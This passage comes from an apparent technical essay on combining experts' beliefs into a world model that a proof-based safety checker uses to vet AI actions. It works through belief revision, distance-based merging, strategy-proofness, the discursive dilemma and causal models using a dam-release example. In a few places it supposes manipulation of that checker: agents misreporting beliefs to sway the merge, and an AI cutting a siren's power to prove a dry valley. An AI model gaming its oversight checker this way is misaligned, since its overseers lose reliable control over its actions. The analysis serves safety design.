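
ALIN gains more from a perfect user because it asks more than twice as many questions, but it would do better with no user than with one who is wrong one time in five. An error rate that high is plausible for questions about another specialist's vocabulary. OAEI's conference task has a version of the answer key that scores each mapping by the share of people who accepted it.

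It may be easier for people to judge the consequences of a mapping than the mapping itself. ContentCVS, a tool that researchers in Spain and Oxford built in 2009–2010, takes this approach. Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *ContentCVS*, describe how a contributor edits a local copy of an ontology and then reconciles it with the shared one:

1. The tool compares the axioms in the two copies, ignoring differences such as the order in which they appear, and the contributor chooses which ones to include.
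2. A reasoner lists conclusions that the combined version has gained or lost. The full list could be infinite, so the contributor selects which kinds to look for.
3. The contributor marks any new conclusions that are wrong and any lost ones that should come back.
4. The tool proposes repair plans, each a set of axioms to remove and a set to add, and shows which copy each axiom came from.

In the gate model, the test engineer would see "every storm load is routine" among the new conclusions at step 2. She could reject it using only her knowledge of her own field, without having read the design engineer's definition of a safe load.

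In a pilot study, all participants could identify both unwanted new conclusions and wanted ones that had disappeared. Most were satisfied with the repair plans and the final ontology. Participants complained that the tool was slow when it had to do a lot of reasoning, and that it displayed too much information when they asked for many kinds of conclusion. The study tested usability, so it isn't strong evidence that the merged ontologies were correct. The complaint about too much information seems serious for a world model, where one mapping could produce thousands of new conclusions and a dangerous one might be far down the list.

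Biologists try to avoid the problem by sharing terms from the start. The OBO Foundry, a group of biomedical ontology projects that includes the Gene Ontology, encourages its members to reuse one another's terms and to write a definition in ordinary language for each new one. The Human Phenotype Ontology, for instance, defines many of its terms using terms from the Gene Ontology and from ontologies of cells, chemicals and anatomy. In 2025, OAEI tested whether programs could reconstruct definitions of this kind, taken from three ontologies. Matcha, the only entrant, got much of this wrong, scoring between 0.47 and 0.55. Writing the definitions in advance is slow, but it avoids relying on a program to reconstruct them later.

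### The dam after the experts define their terms

Suppose the operators now ask B and C what they meant. B says that the gate holds at the reservoir's normal level, and that the spillway is blocked by ice. C found no debris in the spillway but didn't look for ice, and expects the gate to give way under the extra load of a fast release. A, relying on last year's survey, says that everything is fine in every sense. The two claims g and s become four, where a dash means that the expert has no view:

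| Claim | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gate holds at the normal level | 1 | 1 | – |
| The gate holds during a fast release | 1 | – | 0 |
| The spillway is free of debris | 1 | – | 1 |
| The spillway is free of ice | 1 | 0 | – |

A fast release is safe exactly when the last three claims are all true. B and C no longer contradict each other, and in their combined model a fast release is unsafe for two separate reasons. This result is better than those of the earlier methods because it agrees with what both experts believe.

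Splitting a term into two can hide a real disagreement. One safeguard is to require a concrete case where the two meanings lead to different decisions. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compares formal versions of a law by the decisions they lead to, and the operators could do the same with "safe load". If both engineers call 500 tonnes safe but only one calls 700 safe, they probably mean different things by the term, provided they agree on what 700 tonnes would do to the gate.

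A still disagrees with C about whether the gate holds during a fast release, and with B about the ice. Better definitions won't change that. Someone can check the spillway for ice before the storm, but nobody can safely try a fast release to test the gate, so the model needs a rule for whether C's judgement about the gate should override A's.

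## Belief revision and belief merging

C's judgement about the gate should override A's only if the operators have a reason to trust C more. Logicians handle that case with belief revision, which changes one body of beliefs to admit new information that takes priority. When no source has priority, they use belief merging to combine the bodies of belief. The examples here use the experts' original versions so that the results are comparable with those of earlier methods: (1,1,1) from A, (1,0,0) from B and (0,1,0) from C.

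### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory of revision goes by the name AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats a body of beliefs K as a set of statements that already includes everything that follows from it, and describes three ways to change K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that follows from K and p together. If K already implied not-p, the result is a contradiction.
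- Contraction, K − p, removes enough beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up whatever it must to stay consistent.

To revise by p, we can first contract by not-p and then add p. This is called the Levi identity. The Harper identity defines contraction in terms of revision, so K − p contains the beliefs that are in both K and K * not-p.

Suppose the dam model is (1,1,1), and a trusted source tells the operators that r is false. Adding not-r would create a contradiction. Deleting r first isn't enough, because r still follows from g, s and the constraint, so the operators have to delete g or s as well.

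AGM supplies postulates, which are conditions that any acceptable revision must meet, rather than a formula for revision. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, list them in a later form by Katsuno and Mendelzon, where ψ is the current model, μ is the new information and φ is any further statement.

| Postulate | In symbols | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | ψ * μ ⊢ μ | The revised model includes the new information |
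| R2 | If ψ ∧ μ is consistent, ψ * μ ≡ ψ ∧ μ | If nothing conflicts, just add it |
| R3 | If μ is consistent, so is ψ * μ | Revision never introduces a contradiction |
| R4 | If ψ₁ ≡ ψ₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then ψ₁ * μ₁ ≡ ψ₂ * μ₂ | Equivalent wordings give equivalent results |
| R5 | (ψ * μ) ∧ φ ⊢ ψ * (μ ∧ φ) | Revising by μ and then adding φ gives at least as much as revising by both |
| R6 | If (ψ * μ) ∧ φ is consistent, ψ * (μ ∧ φ) ⊢ (ψ * μ) ∧ φ | If φ fits the revised model, the two results are the same |

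Critics have especially disputed one of the postulates for contraction, called recovery, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief that was removed with it. Suppose the model contains "the gate passed a test at 800 tonnes", which implies "the gate has passed a load test". The test report turns out to describe a different dam, so the operators contract by the second statement, and they must remove the first too because it implies the second. Later they learn that their gate did pass a load test, at some unknown load. Recovery then requires them to restore the 800-tonne figure, although they no longer have any evidence for it. Designers of a store that records provenance therefore have good reason to reject this postulate.

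### Deciding what to give up

The postulates allow several answers for the dam. Revising (1,1,1) by not-r could give (1,0,0), where the spillway is at fault, or (0,1,0), where the gate is at fault, or a model that leaves both possibilities open. Delgrande and colleagues point out that AGM doesn't specify which beliefs to give up.

One way to choose is to stay as close as possible to the old model. *A General Approach to Belief Change in Answer Set Programming* (Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues, 2009) describes a well-known rule of this kind, due to Dalal, which measures closeness by Hamming distance, the number of claims on which two states differ. The states (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) are at distance 2 from (1,1,1), and (0,0,0) is at distance 3. The rule therefore keeps only the first two states, so the revised model implies that exactly one part of the dam has failed. That seems overconfident,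 since whatever damaged the gate might also have blocked the spillway.

Another way is to rank the beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant we would be to give each one up. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because giving up q means giving up p too. "g and s" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. When we learn not-r, we must give up "g and s", so we drop whichever of g and s ranks lower. If they rank equally, we drop both and keep only the conclusion that at least one part has failed. We keep the constraint because it ranks above everything else here.

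AGM can use a ranking of claims but can't produce one, so for a world model the ranking would have to come from the claims' provenance. If g rests on last month's load test and s on last year's survey, the revision should drop s.

### Revision favours whoever edits last

Suppose the operators treat each expert's version as new information. Revising (1,1,1) by B's version gives (1,0,0), because R1 requires the result to include everything B contributed. Revising that result by C's version gives (0,1,0). If the operators revise by C's version first, they end up with B's version. A last-writer-wins register has the same bias toward the latest version, although revision at least keeps each version whole.

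The order matters less if the experts submit only what they have found. If B submits only not-s and C submits only not-g, Dalal's rule gives (0,0,0) in either order. But this works only because their findings are compatible. A's "the gate holds" would still erase C's finding if A submitted it last.

A common postulate for repeated revision strengthens the bias. It requires that if a later input contradicts an earlier one, the resulting beliefs must be the same as if the earlier input had never arrived (*Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, 2025). Suppose an inspector reports "the gate holds and the spillway is clear" to a model that has no information on either, and a colleague then reports that the spillway is blocked. The second report contradicts the first as a whole, so the model also loses the finding that the gate holds. The paper discusses a similar case about an adder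 in a circuit. It studies revision by several separate statements at once, which could let a later report cancel one finding without cancelling the others.

R1 can also be relaxed. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) studies operators that can refuse an input and leave the model unchanged. The people running a dam would want this option for an anonymous claim that the gate is fine, but someone still has to decide which inputs are credible.

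#### Better information or a changed world?

Revision assumes that the world has stayed the same and our information has improved. A related operation, called update, handles changes in the world. Suppose the model implies that exactly one of the gate and the spillway is working, and we then learn g (the gate is working). If an inspector found the gate sound, the spillway must be blocked, and revision gives this result. If a crew has just repaired the gate, the spillway could be in either condition. Update allows for both because it changes each possible state separately. The state with only the gate working stays as it is, and the state with only the spillway working becomes one where both work.

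Each contribution to a world model should record whether it corrects an error or reports a change in the world. Without that record, a merge rule can't distinguish two corrections from two conflicting opinions.

### Merging under integrity constraints

*Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews the theory of merging for experts with equal standing. Each expert has a base K, a consistent set of statements, and E is the collection of all the bases. The merge, written Δμ(E), must satisfy the integrity constraint μ. In the table, ⊨ means "implies", and E₁ ⊔ E₂ combines two collections, keeping duplicates.

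| Postulate | In symbols | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IC0 | Δμ(E) ⊨ μ | The merged model meets the constraint |
| IC1 | If μ is consistent, so is Δμ(E) | The merge never creates a contradiction |
| IC2 | If ⋀E ∧ μ is consistent, Δμ(E) ≡ ⋀E ∧ μ | If nobody disagrees, keep everything |
| IC3 | If E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then Δμ₁(E₁) ≡ Δμ₂(E₂) | Equivalent wordings give equivalent results |
| IC4 | If K₁ ⊨ μ and K₂ ⊨ μ, then Δμ({K₁, K₂}) is consistent with K₁ if and only if it is consistent with K₂ | Fairness: a merge of two bases can't favour one |
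| IC5 | Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) | If two groups both select a state, so does the combined group |
| IC6 | If Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) is consistent, Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) | If the groups' selections overlap, the combined group selects only the overlap |
| IC7 | Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ ⊨ Δμ₁∧μ₂(E) | A selected state stays selected if a stricter constraint still allows it |
| IC8 | If Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ is consistent, Δμ₁∧μ₂(E) ⊨ Δμ₁(E) | A stricter constraint adds no new states unless it rules out all the old ones |

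An operator meets all nine postulates exactly when it ranks every possible state by plausibility for each group of experts, subject to a few conditions, and returns the most plausible states that the constraint μ allows. With just one expert, the result is an AGM revision in which μ is the new information.

Merging can also produce knowledge that no expert had. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an abstract example, which can be adapted to a reservoir gate. One expert knows that the gate is overloaded whenever the reservoir is above 90 metres, another knows that the reservoir is at 92 metres, and both disagree with a third expert about something else. The merged model can still imply that the gate is overloaded.

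But if B and C leave out the claims they deny, IC2 makes r true, just as Geolog's rules would.

### Distances for the dam

Most merging operators rank states by their distance from the experts. The distance from a state to an expert is the Hamming distance to the nearest state the expert considers possible. The operator combines each state's distances, for example by adding them up, and keeps the permitted states with the lowest result.

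| State | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0,0,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The merge keeps all three experts' states and leaves r undecided, so a checker that requires r in every state will block the fast release. The merged model still contains "at least one of the gate and the spillway is working", which the experts agree on but the cautious rules lost by pooling individual claims. Voting on each claim would produce the state (1,1,0), which has a sum of only 3 but violates the constraint.

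*Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (Bloch, Lang and colleagues, 2018) describes merging as widening every expert's view until the views overlap. If each expert concedes one claim, the only state they can all accept is (1,1,0), which violates the constraint. If each concedes two, they can all accept (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0).

### Majority and arbitration

Now suppose two experts report (1,1,1) and a third reports (0,0,0). The sum rule is a majority operator, meaning a group's view prevails if enough people repeat it. Konieczny and Pino Pérez contrast it with arbitration operators, which are designed to avoid leaving any expert too far from the result. The main example is GMax, which lists each state's distances from largest to smallest and compares states by their largest distances first, moving to the next only to break a tie.

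| State | Distances, largest first | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1,1) | 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| (0,1,0) | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| (0,0,0) | 3, 3, 0 | 6 |

The sum rule selects (1,1,1) and allows the fast release. GMax selects (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), both of which forbid it.

GMax gives a strange answer here, although it looks like the safer rule. All three experts think that the gate and the spillway either both work or have both failed, but in the merged model exactly one of them works. A checker using this model would approve a slow release that needs only one working outlet, even though the third expert thinks neither works. The number of experts makes no difference. If 99 experts report (0,0,0) and one reports (1,1,1), GMax still selects (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), so a single optimist can get "at least one outlet works" into the model.

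Compromise makes more sense for goals than for facts. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's main example, four flat owners disagree about building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. GMax's result is to build only the tennis court or only the car park, which might be fair to the owners. But Konieczny and Pino Pérez also consider several doctors who recommend different treatments for one patient, where choosing one treatment is clearly better than blending them.

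*Disjunctive Merging* introduces operators that select only among states that some expert accepts. Quota operators, for instance, keep every permitted state that enough experts consider possible. With a quota of one, the merged model would allow (1,1,1) and (0,0,0). It would block both the fast and slow release and preserve the experts' agreement that the two parts are in the same condition. This seems the best of these results for a safety checker, but it lets any one expert block a plan.

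Xu, Zhang and Lin (2013), in *A Forgetting-based Approach to Merging Knowledge Bases*, object to the flat owners' result for a different reason. GMax rules out the pool, although two owners want it, one opposes it and one has no view. They would leave any such disputed claim unknown. For A, B and C, their method must forget g, s and r, leaving only the constraint.

### Can an expert gain by lying?

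In *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011) call a merge strategy-proof if no expert can get a more satisfying result by misreporting her beliefs, even if she knows what everyone else will report. They measure satisfaction in three main ways: whether the merged model is compatible with her beliefs, whether it implies them, and what share of its states she accepts.

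If an expert's beliefs single out one state, as in the dam example, the sum rule is strategy-proof on all three measures, but GMax isn't. Suppose two experts report (1,1,1) and B honestly reports (1,0,0). GMax selects (1,1,1), because its distances from the reports are 2, 0 and 0. If B exaggerates and reports (0,0,0), GMax selects (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), as in the table above. The merged model then includes B's true view and no longer allows the fast release. The same lie would not change the result under the sum rule.

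The sum rule is no longer strategy-proof when experts are unsure. In one of Everaere and colleagues' examples, three friends are planning a holiday, and one gets a result she fully accepts by hiding one of the options she would have been happy with. A fourth measure of satisfaction is how close the merged model comes to the expert's beliefs when it doesn't match them. On that measure, neither the sum rule nor GMax is strategy-proof, even with two experts who each name a single state.

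None of these results covers a contributor with no interest in the truth. If the company that sells the dam's electricity joins A, B and C and reports (1,1,1), the sums for the three tied states become 4, 6 and 6, and the model allows the fast release. GMax gives the same result, so under either rule the company needs only a place on the panel and a simple lie. Everaere and colleagues add that manipulation is a more serious problem with sophisticated artificial agents than with people, because such agents can more easily compute their best misreport.

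### The choice of claims changes the result

The way contributors write a model can influence the merge even under postulate IC3, which requires equivalent wordings to give equivalent results only when they use the same basic claims. Hamming distance counts those claims, so adding or removing one can change the result even if it carries no information.

In the dam model, r is redundant because it follows from g and s. The designers could store only g and s and compute r afterwards, or they could add a fourth claim, d, "the operators can skip the slow release", which is true exactly when r is. The experts' beliefs about the dam would be the same in all three designs.

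| Claims in the model | Sum for A's state | Sum for B's state | Sum for C's state | Sum if both parts have failed | Fast release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g, s | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Safe |
| g, s, r | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Undecided |
| g, s, r, d | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Unsafe |

GMax gives the same three answers. This is a serious defect in a tool for approving dangerous actions, because someone could reverse the verdict by adding a synonym, without changing the experts' claims. For the same reason, storing only g and s, which works well for replicated data, can affect the verdict here.

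One solution is the drastic distance, which is 0 if two states are identical and 1 otherwise. With this distance, the three experts' states tie in all three designs. It also loses information, because a version that differs from B's only on the name of one river gauge counts as far away as one that differs on everything. The other solution is to weight each claim, so that a gate counts for more than a gauge and a synonym counts for nothing, but then someone has to choose and defend the weights.

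### When merging finds the truth

A merged model can represent the experts well and still be wrong. In *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis ask when merging identifies the true state. They extend Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if jurors are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. In their version, each expert can name several possible states. If the experts are independent and equally reliable, and each is more likely to include the true state than any particular false one, the true state becomes almost certain to get the most support as the number of experts grows.

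The sum rule with the drastic distance meets this standard, since it counts how many experts accept each state. With Hamming distance, neither the sum rule nor GMax does. For example, suppose 40 of 100 experts report (1,1,1), 30 report (1,0,0) and 30 report (0,0,0). The first state has the most support, and under the theorem's assumptions it is probably the true one. But its summed Hamming distance is 150, compared with 110 for (1,0,0), so the sum rule with Hamming distance selects (1,0,0), and would still do so with more experts in the same proportions.

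The Hamming rule may be right here, because 60 of the 100 experts think the spillway is blocked. In *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis treat each expert's beliefs as a noisy signal of the true state, so the best rule depends on the noise. Suppose the experts judge only g and s, and get each one wrong independently with the same probability ε < ½. If D of their T verdicts disagree with a given state, the probability of all T verdicts in that state is εᴰ(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻ᴰ. This is highest when D is lowest, so the state with the smallest summed Hamming distance is the most likely one. The paper also mentions simulations by Pigozzi and Hartmann in which the Hamming rule did well with mildly reliable experts in cases like the dam's, where voting claim by claim breaks the constraint.

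The most likely state may still not be likely enough to act on. With only g and s in the model, the sum rule selects A's version. Suppose each expert is right about each part 80% of the time, and each part was equally likely to be working or not beforehand. With two experts saying that g works and one saying it doesn't, g is 80% likely to work. The same is true of s, so the chance that a fast release is safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A merge that outputs only the most likely state leaves out the 36% chance that a fast release is unsafe.

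The theorem also requires more experts than a dam is likely to have. In simulations by Everaere and colleagues with seven claims, each expert included the true state 90% of the time. Finding the true state with more than 90% probability took 40 experts if each false state had a 60% chance of inclusion, and 800 if that chance was 85%. With ten claims and more selective experts (70% for the true state, 40% for each false one), fewer than 50 were enough. The simulated experts were all independent, so fifty engineers who had all read last year's survey would be much less informative than fifty simulated experts.

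### Experts are not interchangeable

The fairness postulate, IC4, forbids the merge from favouring either of two experts. If only A and B contribute, the sum rule keeps both their states and leaves the spillway's condition undecided, even though B's evidence is much more recent.

The obvious remedy is to multiply each expert's distances by a weight. In the three-expert example, the unweighted sums were tied, so the expert with the largest weight wins, however small the margin. The operators therefore still have to decide whom to trust most.

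If they don't know, equal weights are still not a neutral choice. *Merging with unknown reliability* (2021) argues that not knowing who is more reliable is different from knowing that all are equally reliable, and proposes accepting only what holds under every possible weighting. This gives the same result as equal weights for A, B and C, but not for two experts who report (1,1,1) and one who reports (0,0,0). Some weightings give the third expert more weight than the other two combined, which makes (0,0,0) the best state, so the merged model no longer approves the fast release.

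We can sometimes learn about the sources' reliability from the merge itself. *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* (Liberatore, 2016) assumes a reliability ordering of the sources, merges them accordingly and checks the result. If the merge rejects something from a source that the ordering treats as completely reliable, the ordering must be wrong. This check can rule out some orderings, but it can't reveal that B visited the spillway, so the store still needs provenance.

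### Computing the merge

A large model has too many states to list, so for the sum rule a program can use a solver to check whether any permitted state has a total distance of at most k, halving the range of k each time. With 20 experts and 1,000 claims, the total is at most 20,000, so about 15 checks find the minimum. One more check determines whether r is false in any of the best states. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that rules based on repairs are often harder to compute and satisfy fewer of the postulates.

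Designers may be tempted to use a simpler language for speed, but this can limit what the merge can express. Horn rules, which have the form "if these claims hold, then so does that one", are quick for programs to reason with. Creignou, Papini and colleagues (2014), in *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic*, show that merging experts' Horn rules can give a result that no set of Horn rules expresses. This happens with the dam, because "the gate or the spillway works" isn't a Horn rule. One of their remedies adds states until the result fits the language. Here it would add (0,0,0), which loses the experts' one point of agreement but is safe. Another keeps only the state that comes first in a fixed order, which would be dangerous if that state were (1,1,1).

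### Merging richer models

Researchers have extended merging beyond yes-or-no claims. Everaere and colleagues' 2017 survey covers weighted beliefs, constraint networks and systems of competing arguments, among others. Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues merge logic programs, whose rules can have exceptions, such as "the gate holds unless someone has reported a crack". They prove that merging these programs is no harder, in the worst case, than ordinary reasoning with them. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) tests the revision postulates on models that represent several agents' beliefs.

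According to *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions* (2026), distance-based merging is well understood for propositional claims, but not for continuous quantities that each agent divides up differently. Flood models contain many such quantities. For water level, one hydrologist might distinguish only "normal" from "high", while another works in centimetres.

The most useful extension for the dam may be to let each expert rank the states instead of naming one. Each expert could give every state an implausibility score, with 0 for what they expect and higher numbers for states that would surprise them more. B saw the blocked spillway but only assumed that the gate holds. C has strong evidence that the gate does not hold but only glanced at the spillway. A has an old survey and no strong views.

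| State | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| (0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The merge now selects (0,0,0), which was nobody's first choice. Unlike GMax's compromise, this result is supported by evidence, because B saw the blocked spillway and C has good reason to distrust the gate. It also matches what B and C concluded when the operators asked them to define their terms. But the scores have to mean the same thing to every expert. If A habitually scored every alternative at 5, the sums would be 6, 8, 8 and 7, and the model would approve the fast release.

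## Voting on claims and combining causal models

Voting does not require scores with a common meaning, because each expert only answers yes or no to each claim. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a single question with two possible answers, majority voting is the only rule that meets a short list of attractive conditions, such as giving every vote the same weight. But a world model contains many questions, and the answer to one limits the answers to others.

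### The discursive dilemma

Suppose A, B and C vote on each claim in the dam model.

| | Gate holds (g) | Spillway clear (s) | Fast release safe (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The result is (1,1,0), which violates the constraint even though every expert's own answers satisfy it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It first attracted attention in law, where Kornhauser and Sager described three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge accepts both, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. Two judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach, but two would find the defendant not liable.

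Two simple methods give a consistent answer. In premise-based voting, the experts vote only on g and s, and a program computes r. This gives (1,1,1) and approves the fast release, although two of the three experts think it is unsafe. In conclusion-based voting, they vote only on r, and the result blocks the release. The merged model then implies that at least one part of the dam has failed, but not which one.

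Premise-based voting can even approve a conclusion that everyone rejects. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. The same could happen at the dam if a fast release also required an empty valley. One expert might doubt only the gate, another only the spillway, and the third only that the valley is empty.

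For the fast release, conclusion-based voting is always at least as cautious as premise-based voting. Anyone who accepts r must also accept g and s, so if a majority accepts r, majorities also accept g and s. The table shows how often each procedure would approve the release if three experts judged the two parts independently and were right 80% of the time.

| True state of the dam | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
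| --- | --- | --- |
| Both parts work | 80% | 70% |
| One part works | 9% | 7% |
| Neither part works | 1% | 0.5% |

But this doesn't hold for every kind of claim. Suppose a slow release needs only one working outlet, either the gate or the spillway. One expert thinks both have failed, another trusts only the gate, and another trusts only the spillway. Conclusion-based voting approves the release because two of the three think it is safe. Premise-based voting blocks it because two of the three distrust each outlet. The operators therefore can't make a whole world model cautious by using one voting procedure throughout.

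Premise-based voting also rewards lying. If B falsely reports that the gate has failed, the claim that the gate works loses by two votes to one, and the model becomes (0,1,0). B has stopped a release that B believes is dangerous, but the model now wrongly shows the gate as failed, and the operators may send a crew to repair a gate that B believes works.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. Suppose there are at least two experts, and the claims include two independent ones and their conjunction, as g, s and r do. Then no voting rule can meet all six of these conditions:

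| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal domain | The rule accepts any combination of coherent opinions | The rule works only for certain patterns of opinion |
| Anonymity | Swapping two experts' answers doesn't change the result | Some experts count for more than others |
| Systematicity | The result on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Some claims take priority over others |
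| Completeness | The result includes each claim or its negation | Some claims stay undecided |
| Consistency | The result never includes both a claim and its negation | A checker can prove anything |
| Deductive closure | The result includes every listed claim that follows from it | The model can contain g and s but not r |

The dam example contains almost all of the proof. The claims g, s and not-r each have two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two, and systematicity requires the rule to treat the three claims alike, so it must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure adds r, which contradicts not-r. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept r because it rejected not-r. Deductive closure then adds g, which the rule rejected.

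The argument also works for a larger odd number of experts. We can add pairs in which one expert accepts g, s and r and the other rejects them all, which keeps support for the three claims equal. For an even number, we can split the experts equally over r, and the rule must then accept both r and not-r, or neither.

Giving up consistency would defeat the purpose of the checker, and giving up deductive closure isn't really possible because a proof checker lets the AI derive whatever follows from the model. That leaves four conditions to relax.

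#### Restricting the opinions

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting works if the experts' opinions are unidimensionally aligned, meaning that the experts can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of experts, the majority result is then the middle expert's opinion.

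If C had thought both parts had failed, the order A, B, C would work, and the vote would give B's version. With the experts' actual opinions, no order works. List and Pettit mention deliberation as a way to bring opinions closer, but they cite researchers who question whether it does.

#### Giving someone authority

Dropping anonymity allows one expert to decide everything, which keeps the results consistent but wastes the others' knowledge. List and Pettit also suggest a milder version, in which one person decides only when the votes produce a contradiction, and the others can appeal. This would suit a store that reports violated constraints. A chief engineer would rule on the dam if the vote gave the contradictory result (1,1,0), but would have no special power over claims that caused no contradiction.

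#### Voting in order

Premise-based voting violates systematicity because it decides r by a different method from g and s. More generally, the experts can vote on the claims in a fixed order and skip any claim that earlier results have settled.

| Order of votes | Merged model | Fast release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g, s, r | (1,1,1) | Safe |
| r, g, s | (1,0,0) | Unsafe |
| r, s, g | (0,1,0) | Unsafe |

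Whoever sets the order can therefore choose any one of the three experts' versions, and there may be no obviously correct order. Engineers would usually judge the parts first, but if the dam had withstood a similar release last week, they might be more certain of r than of g or s.

#### Leaving claims undecided

The experts could also accept an answer only if a large enough majority supports it. With k claims, List and Pettit require more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For three claims, that is more than two thirds, so fewer than a third of the experts reject each accepted answer. Even if different experts reject each answer, at least one expert accepts all three. That expert's opinions are consistent, so the three answers are too.

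With three experts, "more than two thirds" means all of them. A, B and C agree on none of the listed claims, so the merged model contains only the constraint. For 100 claims, the threshold would be 99%. That is the worst case, and a lower threshold is safe if every possible contradiction involves only a few claims. But one claim can depend on a long chain of others, so a contradiction in a world model might involve many claims.

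#### Other rules and new evidence

Using a different voting rule for each claim doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List proved a stronger theorem in 2007, which doesn't require anonymity. It shows that if a rule respects unanimous votes, gives complete and consistent results, and makes the result on each claim depend only on the votes on that claim, then it is a dictatorship. Allowing some claims to stay undecided helps a little, since a fixed group of experts can then hold the power instead of one. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls List and Pettit's result the first of a long list of such theorems. They don't apply to distance-based merging, because its result on one claim also depends on votes on the others.

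Evidence that arrives after a vote can also make the merged model differ from the result of a new vote. Suppose premise-based voting has produced (1,1,1), and an inspector then finds that a landslide either hit both the gate and the spillway or missed both. The merged model is already consistent with this finding, so the operators don't change it. But if they ask the experts again, and each expert changes as few of the three claims as possible, B and C both move to (0,0,0). A second vote then gives (0,0,0) and blocks the release. Dietrich and List (2024) looked for rules under which updating the merged model always gives the same result as updating the experts' views and voting again, and found another impossibility theorem. The operators of a world model that receives new measurements every day might need to consult the experts regularly.

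Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, writes that outside the courts, people seem to prefer talking until they reach a consensus, though not always by fair means. Talking is probably better than voting for a panel of three engineers, but it is less practical for thousands of AI agents or for an urgent dispute, such as one at midnight with a storm coming.

### Why a checker needs causes

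So far, the merged model has described the state of the dam. But a checker also has to predict what would happen if the AI acted, and a list of true statements isn't enough for that.

Suppose a siren sounds whenever the river is dangerously high. In every past record, the valley was dry when the siren was silent, so an expert might add the rule "if the siren is silent, the valley is dry". An AI could then propose to cut the siren's power and use this rule to prove that the valley will stay dry. The rule correctly describes the past, but it fails once someone interferes with the siren.

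A structural causal model avoids this mistake by recording what depends on what. In the version that Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) use in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, a model M consists of:

- exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model, such as rainfall
- endogenous variables V, whose values the model determines, such as the river level
- a set of possible values for each variable
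- a structural equation for each endogenous variable, which gives its value from the values of the others

A context u fixes all the exogenous variables. To predict the effect of setting X to x, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the other equations unchanged. The notation (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ means that φ would be true in context u after this intervention. If the siren's equation is "siren = river level", cutting the power replaces it with "siren = off". The equation for the river level stays the same, so the model still predicts a flood.

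Unlike an ordinary equation, a structural equation can't be rearranged, because it only works in one direction. The dam's constraint becomes the structural equation r = g ∧ s, so repairing the gate can make a fast release safe, but writing r = 1 in a database doesn't repair the gate.

A, B and C all accept this equation. They disagree only about the values of g and s, which are the context, so merging their causal models is trivial and doesn't settle the dispute about the dam. The shared equation is still useful to the operators. Clearing the spillway is enough to make a fast release safe in B's context, and repairing the gate is enough in C's. Doing both works in every context, so all three experts should accept a plan in which one crew clears the spillway and another repairs the gate before the operators open it.

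### Voting on causal links

Merging causal models is harder when experts disagree about what causes what. We can draw a model as a graph with an arrow from X to Y if X directly affects Y. X is then called a parent of Y. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows returns to its starting point.

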